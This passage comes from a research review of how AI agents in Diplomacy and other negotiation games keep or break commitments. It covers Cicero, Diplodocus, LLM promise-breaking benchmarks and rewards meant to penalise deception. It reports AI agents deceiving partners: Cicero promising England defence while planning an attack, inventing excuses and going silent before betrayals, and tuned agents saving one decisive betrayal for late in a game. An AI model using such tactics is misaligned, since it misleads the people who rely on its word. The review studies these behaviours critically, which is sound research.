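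The agent keeps all its contracts until the first turn on which φ is above one threshold and ψ is below another. From then on it behaves like a Conditional Deviator. Kramár and colleagues set the thresholds by trying a grid of values, playing over 40,000 games against six Sanctioning Agents with each pair, and looking for the pair that won most often. The learning consisted of choosing two numbers, so it is not RL as defined here, although the only criterion was how often the agent itself won.

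| Result for the best thresholds | Peace contracts | Propose-Choose |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts kept | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Extra wins compared with a Sanctioning Agent | 1.7% | 1.0% |
| Average turn of the breach | 82 | 93 |
| Average length of games with a breach | 101 turns | 110 turns |
| Games won when it broke a contract | 53.1% | 52.6% |

The tuned agent kept almost all its contracts because it would have won fewer games by breaking them earlier or more often. This is the study's best evidence that a player who cares only about winning can have good reason to keep its promises.

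But the share of contracts kept makes the agent look more trustworthy than it was. An agent can sign as many as six peace contracts every turn, so it can keep hundreds of promises and break only the few that decide the game. The agent won 53% of the games with a breach, but this doesn't show that betrayal caused the wins, because the agent waited until its rivals could do little to retaliate, and by then it was often close to winning.

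With one winner per game, a 1.7% advantage means winning about 14.5% of games, compared with about 14.3% for each Sanctioning Agent. Some or all of this advantage may be luck, because the margin of error on the comparison after 40,000 games is almost 3% by a rough calculation, and the reported settings were the best of several. Kramár and colleagues treat the advantage as real and note that people sometimes play Diplomacy the same way, keeping their promises until one decisive betrayal late in the game. They suggest that the game's design may reward this strategy for both people and agents.

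### Who pays for punishment

Punishment deters betrayal only if agents continue to punish, and the study's result gives less reason to expect that they will. A Sanctioning Agent gives up some of its own chance of winning to hurt the offender, while every other player benefits from the offender's decline without giving up anything. An agent that learned only from its own wins would have a reason to lower α and leave the punishing to others. If all the agents did so, breaking contracts would become advantageous again.

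The prisoner's dilemma largely avoids this problem because a player gives up little by retaliating. Against a constant defector, a player that defects in return earns 1 point a round instead of 0, so punishing the defector also serves its own interest. In Diplomacy, the orders that hurt an offender most are often not the ones that help the victim most.

Kramár and colleagues examined what might happen if Sanctioning Agents could also break contracts or stop punishing. They concluded that a population of such agents is only near an equilibrium, whereas simple repeated games can have a fully stable cooperative equilibrium. To keep cooperation from eroding, they suggested having the same agents play many games together, or adding reputations or something like a court.

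The inclination to punish was thus a design decision. After a breach, a Sanctioning Agent no longer aims only to win. The Learned Deviator's near-perfect record depended on six co-players with this altered goal, and the experiments provide no evidence that agents rewarded only for winning would have acquired this goal.

### Learning to sign

In *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2020), agents trained by naive multi-agent RL failed to form alliances, but they formed them once they could learn to make contracts with one another.

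*Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) goes further by training three policies for each agent. One proposes the agent's own next action, and another decides whether to commit to everyone's proposals. If all the agents commit, the environment carries out the proposals. If any agent refuses, they all act freely, each using its third policy to choose an action.

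If agents can commit to joint cooperation in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, doing so is the selfish choice, as with the binding contract described earlier. Zhu and colleagues' agents learned to propose cooperation and commit to it, and to reject a plan in which they would cooperate and the other agent would defect. Agents trained independently without this commitment mechanism learned to defect.

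The same mechanism helped in a game where players have to take turns giving way. If both players choose the same action, neither gains anything. If one gives way, it loses 1 point and the other gains 2. No deal covering a single round benefits both players, but players who alternate average half a point each per round. Agents discovered this arrangement when they could commit to several rounds at once.

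Zhu and colleagues made two additions to ordinary RL. Each agent's update accounted for how its proposals affected the others' willingness to commit, much as opponent shaping does. In one version, training also penalised proposals that would leave any player worse off than having no agreement, which gives some weight to the others' interests. More importantly, the agents learned to sign binding agreements. Without a joint commitment, their probability of cooperating fell to zero, so they had not learned a general tendency to cooperate.

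Language models can also negotiate enforceable contracts without RL. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026), two models cross a board of coloured squares, and each needs chips that the other holds. In one version of the game, a player can promise to pay for its partner's later moves and then not pay. The models can also draw up contracts before play, and the software executes some of these automatically. Wyse and colleagues report that such contracts can produce more cooperation than ordinary trading.

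### Learning to keep agreements

*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Global Climate Policy Cooperation* (Moll-Elsborg, Lassen and Pereira, 2026) describes a climate game in which agents learn both whether to sign agreements and whether to comply with them. Four identical countries play from 2016 to 2085. Each year they propose agreements in pairs, accept or reject them, and then decide how much to do about emissions. The agreements cover methane cuts, with effort set at 0, 0.5 or 1. Each agent learns by a standard policy-gradient method to reduce its own costs from climate damage and climate policy. A country that does less than it agreed to pays a fixed penalty.

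Without a penalty, the agreements did little to stop free-riding, because a country can lower its own cost by doing less. Under a fixed plan in which all four countries make the same effort, each bears a cost of 21.78. If one country does less, its cost falls to 21.69 while the others' rises to 21.87. The next table shows results at a medium level of climate damage, with ranges over three training runs. The total cost excludes penalties.

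| Penalty | Total cost to the four countries | Broken commitments | Average effort agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.15–89.50 | Not reported | Not reported |
| Low | 85.10–85.86 | 5–15 of 69 | 0.11–0.68 |
| Medium | 85.25–85.57 | None | 0.19–0.83 |
| High | 85.71–88.53 | None | 0.00–0.32 |

A medium penalty ended the breaches. A high penalty also produced perfect compliance, but the countries promised much less, and in one run at least one country accepted no proposals. Counting only broken promises would make the two penalties look equally good, although the high one led to higher costs.

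Here, unlike in the Diplomacy study, selfish RL taught agents to keep agreements they were free to break. But the designers set the penalty, the environment detected every breach, and no country had to accept a loss to punish another, so the problem that made sanctioning unstable in Diplomacy didn't arise. Moll-Elsborg and colleagues present the work as a proof of concept, and three runs with identical countries support at most a general conclusion about incentives.

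Language models often abandon announced plans when there is no penalty. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on six one-round games. On average, the models did not take the action they had announced in 56.6% of scenarios, usually without mentioning in their reasoning that they were breaking a promise.

However, Shi and colleagues assigned these promises to the models, using every possible combination of announcements, including plans that no sensible player would choose. In one game, a bar is enjoyable only if fewer than half the players go. A model might be told that everyone, including itself, had announced they would go. Staying home would then benefit the model and harm nobody. The 56.6% figure is therefore weak evidence of how often models break promises they have chosen to make.

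### Learning to punish

Agents can learn what to punish more easily than they can acquire the motivation to punish. In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021) let agents observe every act of punishment in their group. Each agent learned from these to classify behaviour as approved or disapproved, and shared norms emerged. But the researchers gave the agents a motivation to punish in line with the group, so the agents did not learn that motivation themselves.

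Reputation, one of the remedies that Kramár and colleagues propose, can also undermine cooperation. *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation* (2023) examines populations in which agents choose their partners and can punish players who have wronged somebody else. Letting the punishers see other agents' reputations hindered the development of just punishment and allowed defection to flourish. Cooperation was highest when reputations recorded both how agents had played and how they had punished, while a record of punishments alone was not enough to make cooperation widespread.

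## Cicero: human data, planning and a design for honesty

DeepMind's agents negotiated through fixed contracts, but people play Diplomacy by talking. A program that joins them needs partners who understand its moves. Meta's researchers first trained an agent by RL without human data and found that it did poorly among players who had learned from human games. They then used human data to build stronger agents, ending with Cicero, which negotiates in English and was designed to be honest. Its honesty is still disputed. The design made Cicero's messages match its current plan, but Cicero could still change the plan after making a promise.

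### Why Meta gave up reinforcement learning alone

In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained an agent called DORA by self-play, starting from random parameters. On each turn, DORA considered candidate orders for every player, estimated the value of the resulting positions, and calculated an approximate Nash equilibrium. One network then learned to propose the orders used in that equilibrium, and another learned to predict the equilibrium's value.

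DORA beat top human players in a two-player version of Diplomacy, France against Austria, with an average score of 87% over 26 games (78% after a correction for luck). That version is pure conflict, whereas the seven-player game also requires cooperation, and DORA's results in it depended on which players it faced. A player's score in the seven-player game is the square of its number of supply centres divided by the sum of the squares of all seven players' numbers, so equally strong players would average 14.3% each.

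| Lone agent | Six co-players | Lone agent's score |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot, built on human games | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | DORA from another training run | 3.2–7.5% |
| RL agent that started from human data | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| RL agent that started from human data | DORA | 3.2% |

Bakhtin and colleagues conclude that DORA learned to play well in an equilibrium very different from the human one. A support order works only if it names the ally's exact move. Two allies attacking a province may not care which of them moves and which supports, but their choices have to match. Copies of one agent can settle on a convention that nobody else follows. The low scores between separate DORA runs are good evidence for this explanation, because both runs used the same reward and training method. DORA's difficulty with strangers was therefore at least partly a failure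 of coordination, which greed alone would not explain.

### A penalty for departing from human play

The next agent, Diplodocus, kept self-play but added a penalty. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, first trained a policy τ to imitate human games. In the search for an equilibrium, each player then maximised

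u(π) − λ D(π ‖ τ)

where u(π) is the player's expected score under policy π, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far π's probabilities depart from those of τ. The number λ sets the weight of the penalty. As the search proceeds, the probability of an action a approaches a value proportional to

τ(a) · exp(Q(a) / λ)

where Q(a) is the action's estimated score. Suppose people choose cautious orders 90% of the time and bold ones 10% of the time, but the bold orders score 5 percentage points more. With λ at 0.1, a player in the search chooses the bold orders about 15% of the time. With λ at 0.01, it does so about 94% of the time.

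Diplodocus assumed that λ varied among players, from 0.0001 to 0.1 after the first turn. It chose its own orders using the lowest value, so the human data barely constrained its play. It used that data mainly to predict what other players would do, and its reward depended only on its own score.

The researchers entered four agents in a tournament of 200 no-press games, each with one agent and six people. The ranks use Elo ratings, which adjust for opponents' strength, and cover the 43 participants who played at least five games.

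| Agent | Use of human data | Average score | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | Stronger penalty in training | 27% | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | Weaker penalty for some simulated players | 26% | 3 |
| BRBot | Trained against imitations of people | 23% | 6 |
| DORA | None | 13% | 32 |

The standard errors are 3 to 4 percentage points, so these scores don't establish that Diplodocus was better than BRBot or the best humans, but its lead over DORA is unlikely to be due to luck. Starting from human data without the penalty was not enough to match Diplodocus. In a separate test among varied programs, an agent trained that way scored 15%, compared with 13% for DORA and 28% to 29% for the two versions of Diplodocus.

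Three expert players reviewed the tournament games without knowing which agent was which. One thought that DORA tried to cooperate but misjudged people, particularly by not allowing for vindictiveness. The three disagreed about Diplodocus-High's ability to cooperate. One rated it as low and thought the agent was "very much in it for itself", another rated it as good, and the third rated it as very strong.

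Diplodocus could also mislead people without words. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu et al., 2026), a collection of first-hand accounts of surprising AI behaviour, includes one from Markus Zijlstra, an expert Diplomacy player who helped develop Cicero. In one game, he played Austria and Diplodocus played Italy. Diplodocus moved into one of his home centres, then built two fleets and repeatedly supported his units where they needed no support. When Zijlstra took this as an offer of friendship and left himself slightly exposed, Diplodocus immediately launched a crippling attack.

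The signals changed what Zijlstra believed and how he moved, but this doesn't show that Diplodocus had planned the attack when it sent them. One of the three experts noticed that Diplodocus-Low seemed to reassess its alliances every turn. Such an agent can offer friendship because cooperation currently looks best, then attack because its partner's response has created an opening.

### How Cicero worked

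Cicero added conversation to this kind of planning. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy by combining language models*, combined a language model trained on human games with planning and RL. In outline, Cicero repeated these steps during a turn:

1. It predicted what the players would do, using the board and their conversations so far.
2. It planned moves that should do well against those predictions, which it kept close to human behaviour by means of a penalty like the one in Diplodocus.
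3. The language model wrote several candidate messages to fit the planned moves.
4. Filters rejected unsuitable candidates, including those that would put Cicero at a strategic disadvantage.

If Cicero planned to move a French army from Burgundy to Marseilles, for example, that move became part of the language model's input. RL helped Cicero evaluate positions and choose moves, while the language model learned its phrasing from people. In Deal or No Deal, by contrast, RL changed the probabilities of the words.

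Cicero played 40 games in an anonymous online league. It scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game. These results alone don't show that Cicero negotiated well, since it could have won through better tactics.

### Which kind of honesty the design covered

According to Park and colleagues, Meta trained the language model on a "truthful" subset of the human data and taught it to send messages that reflected the actions Cicero expected to take. Zijlstra says this makes strategic sense because a lie in Diplomacy makes the victim less likely to trust the liar later, so lying works only if players do it sparingly.

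This is a narrow kind of honesty. Suppose Cicero plays Germany and tells England that its fleet will move to Sweden.

| What happens | Did the design rule it out? |
|---|---|
| Cicero already plans to attack England in Norway instead | Yes, provided the controls work |
| Cicero plans to go to Sweden, then changes its mind and attacks Norway | No |
| Cicero decides to attack Norway and stops writing to England | No |
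| After the attack, Cicero invents an excuse | No, because the excuse is not about its planned moves |

In the second case, the message was sincere when Cicero sent it. England may still rely on it, and nothing obliged Cicero to keep its word or warn England of the change.

In the third case, the controls against lying combined to make Cicero withhold information. Zijlstra recalls that when Cicero planned to betray a player, it generated candidate messages that were honest about its intentions. The filter rejected all of them because revealing the attack would have put Cicero at a disadvantage, so it sent nothing. Cicero also sometimes stopped replying when an ally rejected its favourite plan and proposed a worse one.

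Zijlstra also says that after a move its partner disliked, Cicero would often begin the next turn with a false excuse, apologising for not seeing the partner's message in time. He suspects it learned this from human players, who often say the same after a silence. The excuse worked surprisingly well if Cicero didn't repeat it to the same player, and the partner often kept cooperating. Zijlstra knew the program well, but he doesn't say how often any of this happened.

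### The dispute over the transcripts

Meta's researchers described Cicero as trained to be "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners", and one of them said that it would "never intentionally backstab" its allies. Park and colleagues examined game transcripts and rejected both descriptions. They cite four kinds of evidence:

- Playing as France, Cicero agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then told England that it would defend England if anyone invaded there, and reported back to Germany that they were ready to attack.
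- Also as France, it agreed on a demilitarised zone with England and soon afterwards proposed to Germany that they attack England.
- As Austria, it broke a non-aggression agreement with Russia. When the human player asked why, it replied that it had expected Russia to betray it.
- After a 10-minute technical failure, it told a player that it had been on the phone with its girlfriend.

Cicero invented the girlfriend, but the message had nothing to do with planned moves and probably came from imitating people, so it is weak evidence that a reward for winning taught Cicero to lie. The broken agreements with England and Russia conflict with the ordinary meaning of "never intentionally backstab", because Cicero chose those attacks. But they are consistent with the narrower claim that Cicero never promised peace while planning to attack.

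The first example challenges even this narrower claim. Park and colleagues call it premeditated deception. They argue that Cicero can't have just changed its mind, because it made the promise to England only after agreeing on the attack with Germany. This is the most natural reading of the conversation, but the order of the messages doesn't show what Cicero was planning when it sent each one. Cicero revised its plans as conversations developed, so it could have switched from attack to defence and back.

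Cicero's plan when it wrote to England would show whether the control on messages failed. If the plan already included the attack, the control failed; otherwise, it worked as intended and England was still misled.

Zijlstra's account, published four years after Cicero, supports part of each position. He says that Cicero's messages generally matched its plans, as Meta claimed. But he also describes Cicero staying silent before an attack and inventing excuses afterwards, which is hard to reconcile with being helpful to its partners.

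### Counting broken commitments

Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, organised 24 games to find out how often Cicero broke its word and whether people did so more often. Each game had two to four human players, and copies of Cicero played the other powers. The people knew they would face a computer but not which powers it controlled. They stated their planned moves before negotiating, and marked their own lies and any messages they suspected were lies.

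Cicero won 20 of the 24 games. It filled 99 of the 168 player slots, so it would have won about 14 games if all the players had been equally skilled.

A program translated messages into moves and counted a commitment as broken if the promised move was missing from the sender's final orders. It counted a player as persuaded if they made a move that another player had suggested and that was not in their original plan.

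| Sender and recipient | Messages | Detected broken commitments | Successful persuasion attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cicero to human | 6,960 | 53 (0.8%) | 10.9% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 13,319 | 77 (0.6%) | 7.0% |
| Human to Cicero | 5,151 | 63 (1.2%) | 8.6% |
| Human to human | 2,276 | 35 (1.5%) | 21.1% |

Wongkamjan and colleagues conclude that humans were more deceptive and more persuasive than Cicero. The conclusion about deception depends on counting per message. Cicero wrote about twice as many messages per player as humans, and many messages contain no promise. Per player, the figures are nearly equal, with about 1.3 detected broken commitments for each Cicero and 1.4 for each human.

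The detector was also unreliable. In a check of about 4,800 messages, only 51% of the commitments it flagged as broken had been broken, and it missed 29% of the real cases. It made mistakes when translating complex English, which could have affected the human messages more than Cicero's. It also could not detect broken promises of a general alliance, because such promises don't specify a move. The safest conclusion is that Cicero didn't break specific commitments much more often than people did. That is a weaker claim than its designers made, though the transcripts make Cicero look worse.

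### Lies and persuasion

Humans marked 273 of their messages to Cicero (about 5.3%) and 45 of their messages to other humans (about 2.0%) as lies. There is no comparable figure for Cicero because it could not mark its own lies. The researchers recorded its planned moves, but they used them to measure persuasion and did not check whether its promises were sincere.

Players suspected that 14.4% of Cicero's messages were lies, about twice the rate for human messages. This is poor evidence that Cicero lied more, because players were bad at detecting lies. Among messages between humans, they were right about five of the 162 they suspected and missed 40 of the 45 actual lies.

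The persuasion figures are more reliable, since 81% of the cases the detector flagged were correct. But a person who makes a suggested move may have decided on it for other reasons. People also had reason to discount what Cicero said, because they knew a computer was playing and became fairly good at identifying it. Its low success rate at persuasion may therefore reflect distrust as well as a lack of skill.

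Another experiment tested whether Cicero needed to talk. In 180 games between seven copies of Cicero, three copies could send messages and four could not. Some of the talking copies used ordinary English, others sent only messages about moves, and a control group sent random messages from old games. The more successful of the first two kinds of message added only 0.2 supply centres on average compared with random messages, with a 95% interval from −0.5 to 0.9. Playing France instead of Russia added 2.8. The result supports the view that Cicero won mainly through tactics, although conversation may matter more with people, because copies can predict one another well without talking.

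### General language models at the same game

More recent language models can play full Diplomacy without training on the game. In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) built software that describes the board in text, lets the models exchange messages and collects their orders. They then examined the promises of four mid-2025 models, each playing France in eight games.

One copy of GPT-4o identified the promises in France's messages and sorted them into four types: defence, neutrality, joint attacks and support for another player's units. If a message contained several promises, only the one identified with the greatest confidence counted. A second copy checked the promise against France's next orders. It treated direct violations, indirect violations and failures to act as broken promises.

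| Model | Defence | Neutrality | Joint attack | Support | All promises |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 18.9% | 10.4% | 59.8% | 65.8% | 35.2% |
| Qwen3 | 34.1% | 25.3% | 62.3% | 74.4% | about 44% |
| Mistral Small | 28.7% | 23.2% | 78.1% | 76.0% | about 46% |
| Kimi K2 | 49.3% | 29.9% | 61.6% | 71.8% | 51.2% |

Duffy and colleagues report overall rates of broken promises only for Gemini and Kimi. The overall rates for the other two models are averages of their rates for each type of promise, weighted by how often the model made that type. Kimi made many more promises of joint attacks than the others did, but this explains little of its high overall rate. If Kimi had made the same mix of promises as Gemini, it would still have broken about 48% of them.

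All four models broke promises of attack and support more often than other kinds. Duffy and colleagues take this as a sign that the models understood strategic costs and broke the promises that would most limit their freedom. Another possible explanation is that the models wrote faulty orders. A model can keep a promise of neutrality by staying away, but keeping a promise of support requires an exact and valid order. The game rejected 6% to 14% of the models' orders in the main benchmark, and support orders were a particular problem. Failures to act counted as betrayals, so a model that meant to help but wrote the wrong order could appear to have broken its promise deliberately.

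In a check of 50 messages, three GPT-4o judges with different amounts of randomness agreed 84% of the time, for a Cohen's kappa of 0.5. This is limited evidence that the judges were accurate, and it can't reveal mistakes that all three share. Cicero's rates are shares of all messages, while the language models' rates are shares of promises, so the results don't show that these models were dozens of times less trustworthy than Cicero.

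Conversation may also have restrained some models. OpenAI's o3 outscored Kimi by 3.1 points in games without conversation but by only 0.65 points in games with it, and the smaller lead could easily be chance. Duffy and colleagues suggest that o3's good relationships with its allies made it less likely to take their territory. They did not test this directly, and o3 was not among the models whose promises they checked.

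## Writing values into the reward

Meta tried to make Cicero honest through its training data and controls on its messages. A designer can also change the reward, so that an agent earns more when it considers others, follows a rule or leaves its listener well informed. Experiments with such rewards have mostly produced the intended behaviour in the game used for training. But considerate agents often lose out to selfish ones, an agent can score well on a measure of honesty without being fully honest, and a value learned in one game may not carry over to another.

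### Paying only for good contracts

In *Prosocial or Selfish?*, an early experiment, Sunder, Vig and colleagues (2018) trained pairs of agents to agree on a contract with up to six clauses. Each agent has its own private values for the clauses. The clauses it wants are worth 12 points in total, and those it doesn't want are worth −12 in total. The agents take turns proposing which clauses to include, and they have a deal when one repeats the other's proposal. After 30 proposals without a deal, the negotiation fails.

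A selfish agent's reward was the number of points it got from the contract. An agent that the researchers call prosocial was also rewarded only for its own points, but only if the deal was optimal, meaning that both sides gained and no other contract would have improved one side's result without harming the other's. It lost 0.5 for any other deal, and both kinds of agent lost 0.5 if the negotiation failed. This reward is less generous to the other side than a prosocial reward as defined earlier, because an agent choosing between two optimal deals still prefers the one that gives it more points.

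In the table, a score of 1 means the maximum of 12 points. The best possible deals would have averaged 0.70 for each side.

| Pair | Deals | Optimal deals | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two prosocial agents, trained together | 96% | 82% | 0.65 and 0.66 |
| Two selfish agents, trained together | 88% | 75% | 0.54 and 0.69 |
| Selfish and prosocial, trained together | 92% | 87% | 0.73 and 0.55 |
| Two prosocial strangers | 98% | 63% | 0.51 and 0.68 |
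| Two selfish strangers | 59% | 56% | 0.42 and 0.48 |

Selfish agents outscored prosocial ones in every pairing. But a prosocial agent did about as well against a selfish stranger as another selfish agent did. The two prosocial agents scored 0.44 and 0.50 when they met one of the selfish agents as strangers, and the other selfish agent scored 0.42 against it. Conceding was no worse than holding out because two selfish strangers so often failed to agree. In Trust-and-Split, where two greedy players still shared the coins, a player who conceded to a defector did worse than one who held out. How much an agent loses by being prosocial therefore depends on what happens when both sides refuse to give way.

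The prosocial agents also made mistakes. In one printed negotiation, a contract with clauses 2 and 6 would have given the two sides 11 and 6 points, but two prosocial agents added clause 4, which both disliked, and got 10 and 5. A selfish and a prosocial agent given the same values found the better contract. The worse contract earned the prosocial pair a lower reward, so the problem was incomplete learning, not too much generosity.

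When 38 people played against the four agents, the agents' own scores hardly depended on how selfish they were, averaging between 0.57 and 0.61. People averaged 0.57 to 0.62 against the prosocial agents but only 0.39 to 0.44 against the selfish ones, which reached fewer deals. People received a bonus for each game in which they outscored the agent, which may have made them more willing to refuse deals that would give them the lower score.

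RL had limited control over these agents. The network set only how many clauses of the other side's proposal to change. A fixed rule then changed the ones that most benefited the agent, regardless of the reward used in training. The added value could therefore affect how far an agent conceded, but not on which clauses.

### Envy and guilt

Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, took their reward from a model of human fairness by the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt. In a game with N players, player i's reward is

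Uᵢ = rᵢ − α/(N − 1) · Σ max(rⱼ − rᵢ, 0) − β/(N − 1) · Σ max(rᵢ − rⱼ, 0)

where rᵢ is the player's own points and the sums run over all the other players j. The first penalty applies when others have more, and the second when they have less. Hughes and colleagues describe the two as simple models of envy and guilt. They got their strongest results with α at 5 and β at 0.05.

These weights can be applied to the two divisions of books, hats and a ball from the beginning of the report.

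| Division | First player's reward | Second player's reward |
|---|---|---|
| 6 and 10 points | 6 − 5 × 4 = −14 | 10 − 0.05 × 4 = 9.8 |
| 5 and 6 points | 5 − 5 × 1 = 0 | 6 − 0.05 × 1 = 5.95 |
| No deal | 0 | 0 |

The first player would rather have no deal than the division with the highest total, even though that division gives it more points than the more even division does. It is indifferent between the more even division and no deal. Strong envy can therefore protect an agent from lopsided offers, but it can also make the agent reject trades that benefit both sides.

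The experiments used video games in which five agents collect apples, worth 1 point each. Because the agents eat at different times, the reward compares running totals, in which older apples gradually count for less:

eⱼ(t) = γλ · eⱼ(t − 1) + rⱼ(t)

Here γ is the discount factor, and λ also controls how fast old rewards fade. Because the running total includes past rewards, guilt is stronger than a weight of 0.05 suggests. If γλ is 0.95 and one agent eats an apple at every step while the others get nothing, its running total approaches 20. Guilt then subtracts about 0.05 × 20 = 1 point per step, which cancels the value of the apple.

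In the game Cleanup, apples grow only if some agents leave the field to clear waste from the water supply. In Harvest, apples grow back faster when other apples are nearby, and a patch stripped bare never recovers. In both games, an agent can fine another, losing 1 point itself while the target loses 50. Ordinary selfish learners failed to cooperate in either game.

Guilt worked best in Cleanup. In groups of five guilty agents, two consistently did much of the cleaning, which produced apples for the others and so reduced the cleaners' guilt. Envy did not help there, since fining other agents doesn't clean the water. In Harvest, guilt helped a little and envy helped much more. A single envious agent could restrain the other four by fining those that took too much.

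Part of the benefit came from the timing of the penalties. When Hughes and colleagues delayed them, the benefit disappeared. A selfish learner sees the reward for an apple immediately but the damage to the orchard much later. An immediate penalty lowers its reward at the moment of the offence. Writing a value into the reward can therefore help even agents that would benefit from restraint in the long run but cannot learn this from distant consequences.

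Both values had serious drawbacks. Hughes and colleagues concede that guilty agents are "quite exploitable" and need a group of mostly guilty agents. Envious agents defend themselves, but the fines in Harvest destroyed a large part of what the group gained. In a separate test, an agent could press a button that removed a richer player's apples but gave the agent none. A selfish agent never pressed it, but an envious one did.

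Envy thus gives an agent a motive to punish, which Kramár and colleagues hand-coded into their Diplomacy agents. Those agents turned against a player only after it broke an agreement, but an envious agent has a reason to punish any player who is ahead, honest or not.

### A rule against betrayal and a reward for welfare

Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, used RL to teach moral values to a small language model. The model played the repeated prisoner's dilemma against tit-for-tat. Mutual cooperation earned each player 3 points and mutual defection 1, while a player who defected alone got 4 and left the other with 0. The researchers compared rewards based on two moral theories:

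- The rule-based reward was −3 if the agent defected against a co-player that had just cooperated, and 0 otherwise.
- The welfare reward was the sum of both players' points.

The rule forbids betrayal but doesn't require cooperation. Once both players are defecting, an agent can keep defecting without penalty. Against tit-for-tat, a constant defector would lose the 3 points only once, because its co-player stops cooperating after the first round. The agent can also defend itself against a player that always defects.

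The welfare reward is higher when the agent cooperates, whatever the co-player does. Against a cooperator, the two players' total is 6 if the agent cooperates and 4 if it defects. Against a defector, the total is 4 if the agent cooperates and 2 if it defects. An agent that fully learned to maximise this reward would keep cooperating with a constant defector, getting nothing while the defector got 4 points a round.

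Tennant and colleagues then tested the trained models on four other two-player games. The norm against defecting on a cooperator carried over. The model trained for welfare cooperated in all four games, but in one of them this led to a worse outcome.

That failure suggests that the model had learned to prefer one move rather than to work out which move would benefit both players. In the training game, cooperating always raised the players' total payoff, so both lessons produced the same behaviour and earned the same reward. They would lead to different behaviour in a game where both players earn most by choosing the move that would count as defection in the prisoner's dilemma, because only a model that had learned to raise the total would switch to that move.

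Even the successful transfer is hard to interpret. *MoralReason* (2025) points out that the test games resemble the training game, so good results on them don't prove that a model has learned a general principle. It reports training a model with RL on written moral dilemmas and testing it on dilemmas outside the training distribution. The model's score for how well its answers fit rule-based ethics rose from 0.207 to 0.657. A similar procedure worked for utilitarian ethics, which judges actions by their consequences for everyone, but virtue ethics proved harder to teach. These tests cover a wider range of situations than four small games, but a model gives up nothing by choosing the moral answer, so they don't show how it would act when honesty or fairness would lose it points.

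Developers can also train a value into a model without RL. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) describes a method that begins with a formula for what an agent cares about, either its own payoff alone or its payoff together with a moral concern. The researchers calculated what such an agent would do in a prisoner's dilemma where one player moves first, then fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to copy those choices. The model doesn't have to discover the moral behaviour by trial and error, but the designer has to be able to calculate the right answer in advance, which is easy with two moves and much harder in a free conversation about price.

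### A penalty for misleading the listener

None of these rewards depends on whether the agent tells the truth. Abdulhai and colleagues made the listener's beliefs part of the reward, using their measure of belief misalignment. Suppose a seller describes a house with five features to a possible buyer. Let φ be a list of the facts, with 1 for each feature the house has and 0 for each it lacks. Let b₀ be the buyer's beliefs before the conversation, expressed as probabilities, and bₙ its beliefs after n messages from the seller. The measure is

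(1/n) · (‖φ − bₙ‖ − ‖φ − b₀‖)

where ‖φ − b‖ is the sum of the gaps between fact and belief over all the features. A positive value means that the buyer has become less accurate. A language model estimates the buyer's beliefs from the conversation.

Suppose the buyer starts at 0.5 on every feature, so the initial gap is 2.5. Three sellers each send four messages.

| What the seller tells the buyer | Final gap | Score |
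|---|---|---|
| The truth about four features, nothing about the fifth | 0.5 | −0.50 |
| The truth about three, a lie about the garage, nothing about the fifth | 1.5 | −0.25 |
| Nothing about any feature | 2.5 | 0 |

The seller that lied scores worse than it would have with full honesty, but still better than the one that said nothing. The measure lets true statements offset false ones and counts every feature equally, even if the buyer cares only about the garage. It tracks how well informed the listener is overall, not whether anyone deceived it. Like the speaking reward in the Among Us experiment, it would also credit a false statement that happened to lead the listener to the truth.

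Belief misalignment nevertheless agreed fairly well with human judgment. Twenty people rated how deceptive 60 conversations were. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.79 with this measure, compared with 0.67 for the share of messages that a language model judged deceptive and 0.61 for the share it judged false.

Before the new training, the researchers tested eight language models on four tasks. The speaker was a seller inviting a buyer to view a house, a nutritionist advising a patient, a charity worker asking for a donation, or a player in Deal or No Deal. The scores below are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and higher scores mean more misalignment.

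| Task | Average of the eight models | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|
| House viewing | 0.42 | 0.20 and 0.67 |
| Nutrition advice | 0.40 | 0.13 and 0.61 |
| Charity | 0.53 | 0.47 and 0.66 |
| Deal or No Deal | 0.30 | 0.11 and 0.48 |

Negotiation had the lowest average. Abdulhai and colleagues attribute this to lack of skill, since most of the models played Deal or No Deal badly and gave literal answers. They also say that instruction-tuned models, trained to be helpful and safe, often became more deceptive in strategic tasks, including this one. With instruction tuning, the largest Llama model's score did rise in the house task, from 0.20 to 0.67. In Deal or No Deal, however, the smaller Llama model's score fell from 0.33 to 0.16, and the larger one's stayed at 0.31.

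The researchers then trained the smaller, 8-billion-parameter Llama model on only the house task. They compared several methods, including PPO, a widely used policy-gradient method, and KTO, which learns from examples marked as good or bad.

| Model | Task reward | Belief misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| Instruction-tuned model | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Supervised training on filtered conversations | 0.52 | 0.25 |
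| KTO, rewarded for the task | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| KTO, rewarded for the task and low misalignment | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| PPO, rewarded for low misalignment | 0.40 | 0.11 |

The headline result is a 77.6% reduction in deception by the PPO model compared with the instruction-tuned model. Compared with the base model the PPO model started from, the reduction is about 74%, which is still very large.

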